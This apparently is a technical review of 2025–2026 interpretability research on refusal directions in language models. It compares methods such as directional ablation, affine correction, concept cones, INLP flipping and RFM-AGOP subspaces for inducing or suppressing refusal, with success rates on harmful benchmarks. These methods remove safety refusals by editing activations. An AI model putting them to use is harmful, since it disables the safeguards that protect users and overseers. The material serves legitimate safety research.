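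*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate how claims about a model can go beyond the evidence. If changing the activations at some layer changes refusal, we can conclude that the edit works under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt. The Llama-2 results are an example of the second problem, because they depend strongly on the system prompt.

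There is also a mathematical reason why many directions can have the same effect. For a small edit, adding a vector v changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the activation. If w is a vector for which Jw = 0, then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and adding v + w has the same effect as adding v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that behaviour alone can't single out one vector as the model's representation of a trait.

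Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models, but did not include refusal. Adding a random vector at right angles to the original one made almost no difference to the trait. They also compared vectors estimated by two methods. In one case, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but had about the same measured effects. That result is odd, because such vectors should push a trait in different directions if either has much influence. Two weak vectors would also look equivalent on this measure. The algebra is more convincing than the experiments, although it applies only when edits are small enough for the model's response to be roughly linear.

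### Why zero is the wrong reference point

Marshall and colleagues object to zero as ablation's reference point because typical activations can lie far from it. Their full method extends the affine correction from the first section by adding a chosen amount of refusal:

x' = x − (r·x)r + (r·m₀)r + αδ

Here r is the refusal direction with length 1, m₀ is the average harmless activation, and δ is the difference in means. Every prompt gets the average harmless component when α is 0 (2.8 in the toy model) and the average harmful component when α is 1 (7.8). The preview post by Arditi and colleagues used the α = 1 version to induce refusal, before the paper replaced it with plain addition.

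Fixing the component makes the result depend less on the prompt. With activation addition, the same setting could leave a model answering harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones, because the two kinds of prompt start with different values of the component. Marshall and colleagues tested ten open models and used Llama 3 70B to judge whether each reply was a refusal. In Llama 3 8B, the affine edit brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts close together, and the rates matched almost perfectly when α was slightly below 0 or above 1. Some of the other models were harder to control with any of the methods.

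Marshall and colleagues name only one model that fails under plain ablation, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. It is a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. When they inspected the activations, they found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

The number of layers edited, and not just the reference point, may account for part of the difference between the two methods. *COSMIC* (2025) notes that the original ablation acts across many layers, while the affine edit acts at only one. The paper treats choosing a direction and applying it as separate steps, so researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed.

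Setting the refusal component to zero can also cause problems in transformers. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) studied ablation just before the output in eight transformer models. They checked three of the models for clustering, and in all three the activations clustered around one shared direction, far from zero. If the refusal direction overlaps with this shared direction, even harmless text has a large component along the refusal direction, and setting that component to zero disrupts the text. Half of Gemma-2-9B's replies collapsed into repetition. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edit was too weak, and 86% of replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal.

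Dang and Ngo compared two remedies, both linear or affine. One shifts the reference point, as Marshall and colleagues do, and the other removes the shared part from the refusal direction. On the three models with the most overlap, the share of harmless answers that were substantially rewritten was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with the first remedy than with the second. Even with a sensible reference point, the edit can therefore cause a lot of off-target damage, because it also removes ordinary variation along the shared direction.

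Their results also show that a collapsed model can look like an almost complete success or failure, depending on which safety classifier scores its replies. Two widely used classifiers scored the same 120 garbled replies from Gemma-2-9B. One labeled 1.7% of them harmful, and the other, Llama Guard 3, labeled 98.3% harmful. Arditi and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama Guard, but their other checks suggest that their edited models stayed coherent.

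Marshall and colleagues suggest that control remained imperfect either because the direction was poorly estimated or because the edit's erasure was incomplete. They tried LEACE, arguably a more suitable linear eraser, but it brought no improvement and often made the results worse. In theory, LEACE can leave both classes on the refusing side of a threshold, which makes its failure here less surprising and only weak evidence that refusal needs a nonlinear edit.

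### How much of a change one direction explains

Comparing harmful with harmless requests mixes refusal with everything else that differs between them. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, avoided much of this problem by keeping the request the same and appending either a harm-related word or a neutral word of similar length, both unrelated to the request. For each of eight models, they subtracted the neutral activation from the harm-related one and averaged the differences across 96 prompts and 24 word pairs to get a direction.

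Different words shifted the activations in similar directions. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model used to develop the method, the average shifts for 21 of the 24 words had cosines of 0.82 to 0.96 with the overall direction. When both the word and the prompt were new, the shift still pointed the expected way in 95% of cases.

Appending a harm-related word to each prompt in a common set raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues then pushed the activations back along the direction while leaving the word in the prompt. This removed 41% of the rise in Llama-3.2-3B and 92% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Phi-4-mini, with the other models in between. Pushing the activations the opposite way on the original prompts raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 points.

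Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. Because a random direction might affect the model less in general, the random directions were also lengthened until they disturbed the model's output on harmless prompts as much as its own refusal direction did. The model's own direction still had a larger effect on refusal in every model. On Qwen3.5-4B, whether the model did the task changed along with whether it used refusal language.

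The percentages don't measure what share of refusal lies in one dimension. The researchers shifted activations back along the direction by more than the average appended word had shifted them forward, so a figure of 92% may include some overcorrection. The edit may also have removed too little, because it covered only the last two tokens before the reply. The model could still attend to the appended word while writing, which might explain some of the 59% that survived in Llama. Other directions might explain it too, and the experiment can't tell these explanations apart. It does give strong evidence, across models from four families, that the direction has a specific effect on refusal.

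### A threshold that looks like nonlinearity

The same edit can have different effects on different prompts. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, found an example in Qwen3.5-VL-27B. They compared prompts containing a harmful statement with versions that turned the statement into a question, and with versions that added "Yes" after the question. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by "Yes". For closer study, they picked the 13 cases in which the model refused only the statement.

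They then took the difference between the activations for the statement and for the question with "Yes", and kept only the part along the shift from statement to question. This component restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases when added to the question with "Yes", and in none when added to the plain question.

A difference in starting points, rather than a failure of linearity, seems to explain why one vector has two different effects. The plain questions started with a lower component along the refusal direction, which Xu and colleagues had estimated from separate prompts. When they also made up this shortfall, refusal returned in 11 of 13 cases, compared with only one when they used a random vector of the same size.

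A threshold on one direction would produce this pattern. Suppose the model refuses whenever the component along r, r·x, exceeds 6, and this component is 5 for the question with "Yes" and 3 for the plain question. Adding a vector that contributes 2 along r raises them to 7 and 5, so the model refuses only the question with "Yes". Adding another 2 to the plain question brings it to 7 as well, and the model refuses it too. Both edits are linear, and the nonlinearity is in the threshold that determines whether the model refuses.

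The threshold explanation also predicts that the added vector should lose its effect without its component along r. When Xu and colleagues removed that component, the number of restored refusals fell from 11 to 1. The explanation also fits an earlier result from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found that refusal rates rose with steering strength and then levelled off, as they would if more prompts crossed the threshold until few remained below it. Some directions reached the plateau sooner than others, so two directions can produce the same refusal rate under strong steering but different rates under moderate steering.

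However, a threshold along one direction doesn't show that refusal is one-dimensional. In the earlier example with two coordinates, a prompt at (1, 1) gets an answer until we add more than 1.5 to each coordinate, and then it gets a refusal. This also looks like a threshold along one direction, although the model is using a two-dimensional rule. To tell a one-dimensional rule from a two-dimensional one, researchers need to compare prompts with similar components along r and check whether the model answers or refuses them alike.

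Xu and colleagues scored prompts by the component of their later-layer activations along the difference in means between refused and answered prompts. A randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one more than 99% of the time, so exceptions like (8, 1) and (3, 3) must have been rare. But the prompts were all variations on one format, and activations in later layers already reflect much of what the model is about to write. The 13 cases were also a selected group from a single model, and Xu and colleagues say that their results don't imply that one direction fully determines refusal.

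In these cases, a threshold on one direction explains most of the apparent nonlinearity. This is no reason to prefer a nonlinear edit, because an affine edit can set r·x to a single value below the threshold for every prompt. Subtracting a fixed amount is less reliable, because r·x will stay above the threshold if it starts high enough.

### How the direction acts on later layers

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used activation addition to cause and prevent refusals in three models from different families, and traced how later layers turn this edit into a different reply. About 10% of the connections between later components were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect on the model's choice of tokens.

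Attention selects which earlier tokens to draw on and carries information from them to the current token. Cheng and colleagues held first one and then the other of these parts at its unedited values and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared. Fixing the selection of tokens reduced the effect by only 8.83% on average, while fixing the information carried reduced it by 64%. The direction therefore mainly changes the information that attention carries and has little effect on which tokens it selects.

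This helps explain why such a simple edit works on so many prompts. If the choice of tokens stays fixed, an attention head outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a matrix W. The weights a₁, a₂, … always add up to 1. Adding the same vector s at every token position therefore gives

Σ aⱼW(xⱼ + s) = Σ aⱼWxⱼ + Ws

The extra term Ws is the same for every prompt, apart from the rescaling that models apply to their activations. Along this route, a linear edit early in the model stays close to linear in later layers.

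The other main route, through the multilayer perceptrons, is nonlinear. When Cheng and colleagues blocked the direction's immediate effect on these networks, the steering effect fell by about 45%. The networks could be one source of the threshold. Another is the choice of the next token. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a small change in the scores can replace an opening like "I cannot" with the start of an answer.

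Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference in means with two vectors that they had trained to control refusal. The three vectors were not very similar, with pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through largely the same connections. The overlap was around 90%, and the connections identified for one vector worked well for the others. The vectors also shared many of their most important coordinates. Several directions can thus control refusal without each having a separate mechanism, because later layers may respond to a part the directions share.

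Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and that text can lead them to refuse even when their activations are edited. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested steering on 100 harmful instructions that such models had refused. Steering was less effective when the chain of thought stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it during steering. A chain of thought written under steering also affected the answer after the steering stopped. An edit that acts only on the final answer can therefore fail because the chain of thought already supports refusal, and a nonlinear edit at that stage would have the same problem.

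## Experiments that remove several directions

Removing one direction left some refusals in place, most visibly when the Llama-2 models had their default system prompt. Researchers have since searched for other directions that affect refusal and tried removing several at once. Removing several directions is still a linear edit, so even if one is not enough, a nonlinear method may not be needed. Some of the best-known results show that there are many directions, each of which works alone, so they are not evidence that one direction is too few.

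### Finding a direction by its effects

A difference in means comes from activations alone, and researchers check only afterwards whether it controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues searched from the start for directions with the right effects. They required a refusal direction to have two properties:

- Monotonic scaling: adding more of the direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting more makes it less likely.
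- Surgical ablation: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

The search starts with a random direction and adjusts it in small steps to reduce a loss, without changing the model. The loss has three terms. The first is high if the model still refuses harmful requests after the direction is ablated, the second if it still answers harmless requests after the direction is added, and the third if ablation changes its replies to harmless requests.

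Ablating the optimised direction stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means on seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For every model, the two success rates on JailbreakBench were within 2.3 percentage points of each other. Ablating the optimised direction had smaller side effects, especially on TruthfulQA, the benchmark where scores fell most in the experiments by Arditi and colleagues.

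| Model | Unedited | Difference in means removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On average, the optimised direction avoided 40% of the loss in TruthfulQA scores, so that share of the damage came from a poor choice of direction and not from removing refusal itself. The remaining 60% could be because refusal shares a direction with a more general tendency to challenge the user, or because the search missed a better direction. In Qwen 2.5 3B, giving more weight to preserving harmless replies reduced the damage to benchmark scores while barely weakening the edit, but beyond a certain weight the edit largely stopped working.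 This suggests that some of the damage is hard to separate from the effect on refusal.

The usefulness of a difference in means also depends on where it is computed. Wollschläger and colleagues computed differences at many layers and token positions in Qwen 2.5 7B, and only one both induced refusal when added and left harmless replies nearly unchanged when ablated. Ablating one of the others could therefore have failed even though the model has a suitable direction.

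The optimised directions still depend partly on the earlier method. The search needs examples of the target replies, and the researchers generated these by editing each model along its difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same target replies for every search may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then extended the search from single directions to whole sets of them. They looked for N unit vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles, such that every combination

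r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

has both properties of a refusal direction. These combinations form a concept cone. The weights can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction makes refusal less likely. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane.

To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much worse at five dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models have more room in their activations, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the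 1.5-billion-parameter one. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in ways other than activation size.

A cone can have several dimensions even when the decision to refuse depends on only one, so a four- or five-dimensional cone does not show that these models represent refusal in four or five dimensions. Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 6, and the average activation is (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Ablating the first coordinate turns (5, 5) into (0, 5), which lowers the sum to 5, so the model answers. Ablating the second coordinate works equally well. Adding 6 to either coordinate of a harmless prompt's activation raises the sum from 2 to 8, so the model refuses.

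Every direction between the two axes passes as well. For a unit vector (a, b) with no negative entries, the sum after ablation is

5 − 10ab

which is never more than 5. Adding six times the vector to the harmless average gives a sum of 2 + 6(a + b), which is never less than 8. The model therefore has a two-dimensional concept cone, although its decision depends on a single number, the component along (1, 1). The cone contains that direction along with many others that overlap with it.

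The same toy model explains some details of the results. If five coordinates share the total equally instead of two, ablating one removes only a fifth of the total, so the directions at the edges of the cone become less effective as the number of dimensions grows. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that the basis vectors, which lie at the edges, tended to degrade first. They also found that inducing refusal was easier than stopping it. In the Qwen models, nearly all directions could induce refusal even in the larger cones. We'd expect this if the directions merely overlap with the one that controls refusal, because adding more of a direction can make up for a small overlap, while ablation can only remove the component already present along the direction.

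One experiment seems to support the researchers' conclusion that the directions capture complementary parts of the refusal mechanism. They ablated several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone, one at a time, and kept the best result for each prompt. With few attempts, this stopped more refusals than ablating a single direction and generating the same number of replies with some randomness. With many attempts, the randomness mattered more than the choice of direction.

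That may be right, but the toy model shows that different directions can work for different prompts even when one direction works for all of them. The model answers a harmful prompt at (8, 1) after we ablate the first coordinate, which leaves a sum of 1, but not after we ablate the second, which leaves 8. The reverse is true for a prompt at (1, 8). The two directions are complementary, yet ablating the single direction (1, 1) makes the sum zero for both prompts.

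### How directions at right angles can interact

The basis vectors of a cone are at right angles, so ablating one leaves the components along the others unchanged at the point of the edit, but it can still change them in later layers. Suppose the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, so that an activation of (4, 3) becomes (4, 5). If we ablate the first coordinate before this layer, the input is (0, 3) and the output is also (0, 3), so the second coordinate is 3 instead of 5. This layer is linear, and the nonlinear layers of a real model can create more complicated dependencies.

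Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful instructions. In later layers, ablating either direction reduced how strongly the activations pointed along the other, so ablating two orthogonal directions can still disrupt the same computation.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer considered. The condition covers both linear and nonlinear effects because it uses the activations that the model computes after each edit. To find such directions, they penalized any change in these cosines during the search.

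The researchers found several directions that were representationally independent of the difference in means and of one another. All of them stopped more refusals than random vectors did, but each new direction tended to be less effective than the one before. One of the more effective ones worked on roughly 36% of harmful requests, while the difference in means worked on 69% to 80% in most of the models. The researchers also showed that changing a prompt's text can lower the component along one of these directions.

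In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of the independent directions together stopped more refusals. Ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means alone, but further directions added little. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not help, so the gain is less likely to have come simply from removing more dimensions.

This is good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal in that model. Wollschläger and colleagues go further and call them distinct mechanisms, which is harder to establish. Suppose the model that refuses when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 6 doesn't mix the two coordinates in any layer until the final decision. Each coordinate can then change without affecting the other, but the two are still added together at the end. The experiments could miss this mixing because the penalty didn't cover the layers nearest the output. Removing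 a single direction could also eliminate the effect of both signals, even if they are independent.

### Several that suffice, or several that are needed

Removal depends on the smallest number of directions that can be ablated together to stop refusal without damaging other behaviour. Every direction in a concept cone must work by itself, so if a cone meets this definition, the smallest number is one, whatever the cone's dimension. A large cone is evidence that removal with one direction is easy, because many directions would work.

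Suppose instead that a model refuses whenever either of two coordinates exceeds 2.5. Some harmful prompts are at (7, 1), others are at (1, 7), and harmless prompts are at (1, 1). Setting the first coordinate to its harmless value of 1 stops the model from refusing the prompts at (7, 1), but it still refuses those at (1, 7), so removing refusal for both groups requires intervening on two directions.

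A compromise direction between the two axes doesn't help either. Any direction (a, b) of length 1 has either a² or b² at least one half. If it is a², then setting the component along (a, b) to its harmless value leaves the second coordinate of (1, 7) at

1 + 6a²

which is at least 4, so the model still refuses. If it is b², the same thing happens to (7, 1). Plain ablation also fails for every direction. Removing both directions, and restoring the harmless values, sends every prompt to (1, 1), which the model answers. Subtracting a large fixed vector would stop all the refusals too, but it would push harmless prompts just as far from their usual position.

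*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to give a model several directions that can each cause refusal, so that removing one leaves the others in place. While the model learns to refuse, the method removes the span of all the refusal directions found so far, which encourages the model to develop a new one that doesn't depend on them. The number of directions that must be removed to stop refusal therefore depends partly on training, and a result from one model may not carry over to another.

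An experiment in which several directions do better than one can still mislead, because the single direction may be a bad estimate. Say refusal depends only on the first coordinate, but a researcher estimates the direction as (0.8, 0.6). Ablation then turns an activation of (10, 0) into

(10, 0) − 8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.6, −4.8)

and 36% of the refusal signal survives. Removing a second direction, (0.6, −0.8), eliminates the rest. Two estimated directions beat one here, but the correct direction would have been enough on its own. To show that several directions are needed, researchers have to search for the best single direction as hard as they search for the best subspace.

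### Projection and reflection

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared the difference in means with INLP, the method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction it uses. The probes give a subspace of several directions, and the researchers tried two ways of editing activations with it. If Px is the part of an activation x that lies inside the subspace, these edits are

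- nullspace projection: x' = x − Px
- counterfactual flipping: x' = x − 2Px

Projection is the subspace ablation from the first section. Flipping reverses the sign of Px, which reflects the activation to the other side.

On five open chat models, projection consistently suppressed refusal less than flipping did, while flipping was competitive with directional ablation along the difference in means. When Rocchetti and Ferrara flipped only the leading directions in the subspace, they kept most of the effect, and the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, stayed close to its original level. Most of the directions that INLP found therefore contributed little to refusal, much as most of its rounds were unnecessary for removing gender information from word vectors.

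Projection suppressed refusal less than ablation along the difference in means, which is surprising because projection should remove more of the information about harm. If INLP runs until the average harmful and harmless activations match, the subspace it removes must contain the whole difference in means. Projection then removes everything that ablation would remove at the same point in the model, and other directions too. This may have happened because INLP stopped before the means fully matched, or because the two methods acted at different layers. Removing the extra directions could also have moved the activations to a region where the model still tends to refuse.

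Rocchetti and Ferrara found that projection left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. To see why this could matter, suppose the component along a single direction averages 3 for harmful prompts and −3 for harmless ones. Projection sets the component to 0, while flipping changes the harmful average to −3, the same as the harmless average.

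| Edit | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 |
| Flipping | −3 | 3 |
| Affine correction to the harmless average | −3 | −3 |

If the model refuses whenever the component exceeds −1, projection leaves every prompt above the threshold. Flipping brings the harmful prompts down to −3, and the model answers them.

Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite, and they call for more work on the distinction. A simpler explanation consistent with the table is that setting the component to zero gives it a value that neither kind of prompt normally has. Zero is "absence" only in a geometric sense, since an ordinary harmless prompt, which contains no harm in the everyday sense, sits at −3. Marshall and colleagues identified the same problem with using zero as a reference point, though here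 zero falls between the clusters instead of beyond them. The affine correction would help test this explanation. If setting the same subspace to its average on harmless prompts worked as well as flipping, the position of the activations would explain the result without a special representation of opposites.

Flipping the activations for every prompt moves harmless prompts to where harmful ones used to be, so we should expect over-refusal. Flipping only those for harmful prompts would avoid this, but the rule as a whole would then be nonlinear. Flipping also erases nothing, because doing it twice restores the original activation. Any linear probe that could detect harmful prompts before the edit can still detect them afterwards if its weights are adjusted to match. Projection comes much closer to erasing the concept but does less to stop refusal, so success at one goal doesn't guarantee success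 at the other, in real models as well as in theory.

### Models on which one direction mostly fails

The best evidence that some models need several directions comes from Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. The method starts with a recursive feature machine (RFM), which predicts whether a prompt is harmful by comparing its activation with those of labelled prompts. Unlike a linear probe, this predictor can follow a curved boundary. To find the directions that matter to it, the method uses the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

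M = average over prompts of g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the prediction, the direction in which a small step changes it fastest. Multiplying g by its transpose gives a matrix that records the direction but ignores its sign, so opposite gradients reinforce each other instead of cancelling. The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions along which the prediction changes most. The method then measures similarity along these directions and repeats.

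A linear predictor has the same gradient everywhere, so M would contain only one direction. A nonlinear predictor can reveal more. In the earlier example with two classes at opposite corners of a square, the product x₁x₂ separates the classes. Its gradient at (x₁, x₂) is (x₂, x₁), which gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for one class and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for the other. Averaging the four outer products gives

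M = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

so both directions matter equally. The difference in means for the same points is zero and would have revealed nothing.

The predictor is nonlinear, but the edit that follows is linear:

x' = x − Σ (μᵢ/μ₁)(vᵢ·x)vᵢ

Here v₁, v₂, … are the eigenvectors and μ₁, μ₂, … are their eigenvalues, in decreasing order. The edit removes the first component completely and only a fraction of each later one. If μ₂ is 40% of μ₁, for example, 60% of the second component remains. Winninger chose this scaling to limit collateral damage, so removing "five directions" in these experiments removes less than a full five-dimensional ablation would.

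The directions came from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and sentence structure, in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. Winninger tested the directions on HarmBench, counting a success when the model both agreed to answer and gave harmful information. The Qwen3 models reason before they answer, unlike Qwen2.5 7B.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | One RFM direction | Three | Five |
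|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction from Qwen3 8B mostly failed to suppress refusal, while removing three succeeded more often than not. Removing up to ten random directions made no difference to that model, so the improvement didn't come from disruption alone. The control was less conclusive for Qwen3 1.7B, where removing random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%. The edit was much weaker when it removed every RFM direction except the first, so the later directions help mainly in combination with the first.

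Winninger concludes that large reasoning models encode refusal in a subspace of several dimensions, which makes edits along one direction inadequate. The results for Qwen3 8B give some support to this, but they depended heavily on which single direction was tested. The difference in means succeeded on 7% of requests, while the first direction from the cone method of Wollschläger and colleagues succeeded on 23%. Given this gap, a better single direction might exist. Only the cone method optimises for the behaviour itself, and Winninger ran its search with the model's reasoning switched off, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

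The number of directions also doesn't explain the difference between the methods. On Qwen3 8B, the cone method reached 34% with five directions, less than half of what the RFM method achieved with the same number. A method that clusters harmful prompts by topic reached 37%. The cone method may do worse than RFM partly because it looks for directions that each work alone, which RFM doesn't require. Such a search could miss directions that work only in combination.

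The later RFM directions also don't behave like refusal directions in the sense of Wollschläger and colleagues. When Winninger added each direction to Qwen3 8B's activations on harmless prompts, the first induced refusal. The second induced refusal on some prompts but soon produced nonsense, the third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth never induced refusal. So these directions don't form a concept cone, even though removing the later ones along with the first stops many more refusals. The later directions may carry information that the model uses to determine whether to refuse, but be unable to trigger a refusal alone. They may also correct errors in the first direction, as in the (0.8, 0.6) example, or interfere with something else that refusal depends on.

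It isn't clear what makes the larger Qwen3 models harder to edit. Size alone can't explain it, since Wollschläger and colleagues had a 76% success rate on Qwen 2.5 14B with the difference in means, compared with 6% for Qwen3 14B here. The two experiments used different prompts and judges, though. Reasoning doesn't fully explain it either, because Qwen3 1.7B also reasons and one direction worked on it most of the time. Winninger compressed all the models to fit them on a laptop, and tested few outside the Qwen3 family.

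Winninger calls measurement the main problem with the study. Two language models judged the replies and agreed 84% of the time. That much disagreement makes small differences unreliable, such as the drop from 77% to 75% for Qwen2.5 7B, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 7% to 62%. After the edits, Qwen3 8B kept its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen3 14B's score fell for reasons Winninger could not explain, so the edit damaged that model without stopping most of its refusals.

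Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) found in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* that ablating several directions suppressed refusal more effectively than ablating one. Young describes a March 2026 study in which researchers used an affine optimal transport map to match activations from harmful prompts to those from harmless ones. They reported that this suppressed refusal better than earlier methods.

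### Why more dimensions need not mean a nonlinear edit

Winninger suggests that refusal is geometrically complex once the prompts are diverse enough. Linear probes on Qwen3 8B detected harmful prompts almost perfectly in a mostly English dataset dominated by cybersecurity, but did much worse on a multilingual one. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 91% on the English part of the multilingual dataset and about 82% on the translations. But Llama Guard 3 computes its own activations from the text, so its advantage over the probes could mean that Qwen3 8B represents harm nonlinearly, or only that it represents harm less well. The labels also record whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model refuses it.

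Even a very complicated rule for refusal would not by itself call for a nonlinear edit. Let the model's decision depend on k components of an activation through any function f, however curved:

decision = f(v₁·x, …, v_k·x)

where the directions v₁ to v_k are at right angles and have length 1. Now choose a harmless prompt with activation m that the model answers, and give every other prompt the same k components:

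x' = x − Σ (vᵢ·x)vᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·m)vᵢ

This edit is affine. After it, the decision is f(v₁·m, …, v_k·m) for every prompt, so the model always answers. The shape of f doesn't matter because its inputs no longer vary.

The edit also removes everything else the model represents along those k directions. Removing a few directions out of several thousand may do little damage, but the damage is likely to grow with k. A nonlinear edit could do less damage if it changed only the combinations of components that lead to refusal. The case for nonlinear removal therefore depends on how much useful information shares the subspace with refusal, which can't be determined by counting directions. This argument also assumes that the decision to refuse depends only on the activations being edited, but in a reasoning model it can also depend on the text of the chain of thought.

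Of the models above, Qwen3 14B is the strongest candidate for a failure of linear removal, since editing five directions stopped few refusals and still did some damage. But the later directions were only partly removed, and a linear edit could use far more than five. Winninger had no computing power left to run the cone method on this model and did not test a nonlinear edit on it.

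## Experiments that compare kinds of refusal

Most of the experiments so far counted only refusals of harmful requests. Researchers have also compared these with refusals given for other reasons, which helps show whether one linear edit could stop them all.

### Eleven categories, eleven directions

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of request. Six involve safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The last is over-refusal, although the researchers built its direction by comparing unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound similar.

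Each direction is the average activation on prompts that should be refused minus the average on harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and over-refusal) to 0.92 (hate speech and crime). The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, and the directions for the four other kinds of request formed another. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

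Two refusal directions can have a cosine as high as 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common. Ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5. This would happen even if the three sets of prompts differed only in topic or wording.

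In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues avoided the shared starting point by giving each refused prompt its own control. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, so the model should say it doesn't know. Another makes a comparable request about something real and sensitive, which the model should refuse for safety reasons. The other two are controls, changed slightly to make them answerable.

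They compared the average shift from control to refusal for each of the two kinds of refusal, in three chat models and in versions of those models that they had trained further on both kinds. At the layer where the two shifts agreed most, their cosines were between 0.70 and 0.79. This is better evidence of a shared component than the cosines from Joad and colleagues, although choosing that layer gives the highest possible agreement.

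A linear probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The part of the shift specific to knowledge refusals became prominent only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to refuse comes before the reason for it. If so, editing the shared component could stop both kinds of refusal. They found that adding either direction generally made the models refuse more, but they didn't test whether removing one direction would stop the other kind of refusal.

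### Adding a direction is easier than removing one

Joad and colleagues tested both edits on three models. To test addition, they used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each kind. With strong steering, the refusal rate on harmful prompts reached at least 88% in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, and the rate on harmless prompts rose almost as far. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests, which did not change Qwen 7B's refusal rate.

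They conclude that the directions all act as a single control over refusal, but this holds mainly under strong steering. At moderate strength, steering Gemma along the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47% of harmless prompts, while steering along the direction for crime made it refuse all of them.

The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals that all cited the model's limitations, while the safety directions mostly led to refusals that cited harm or ethics. To check that this wasn't just an effect of topic, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the subject the same. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests for something the model can't do, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations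 from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of six such rewrites changed the reasons as intended.

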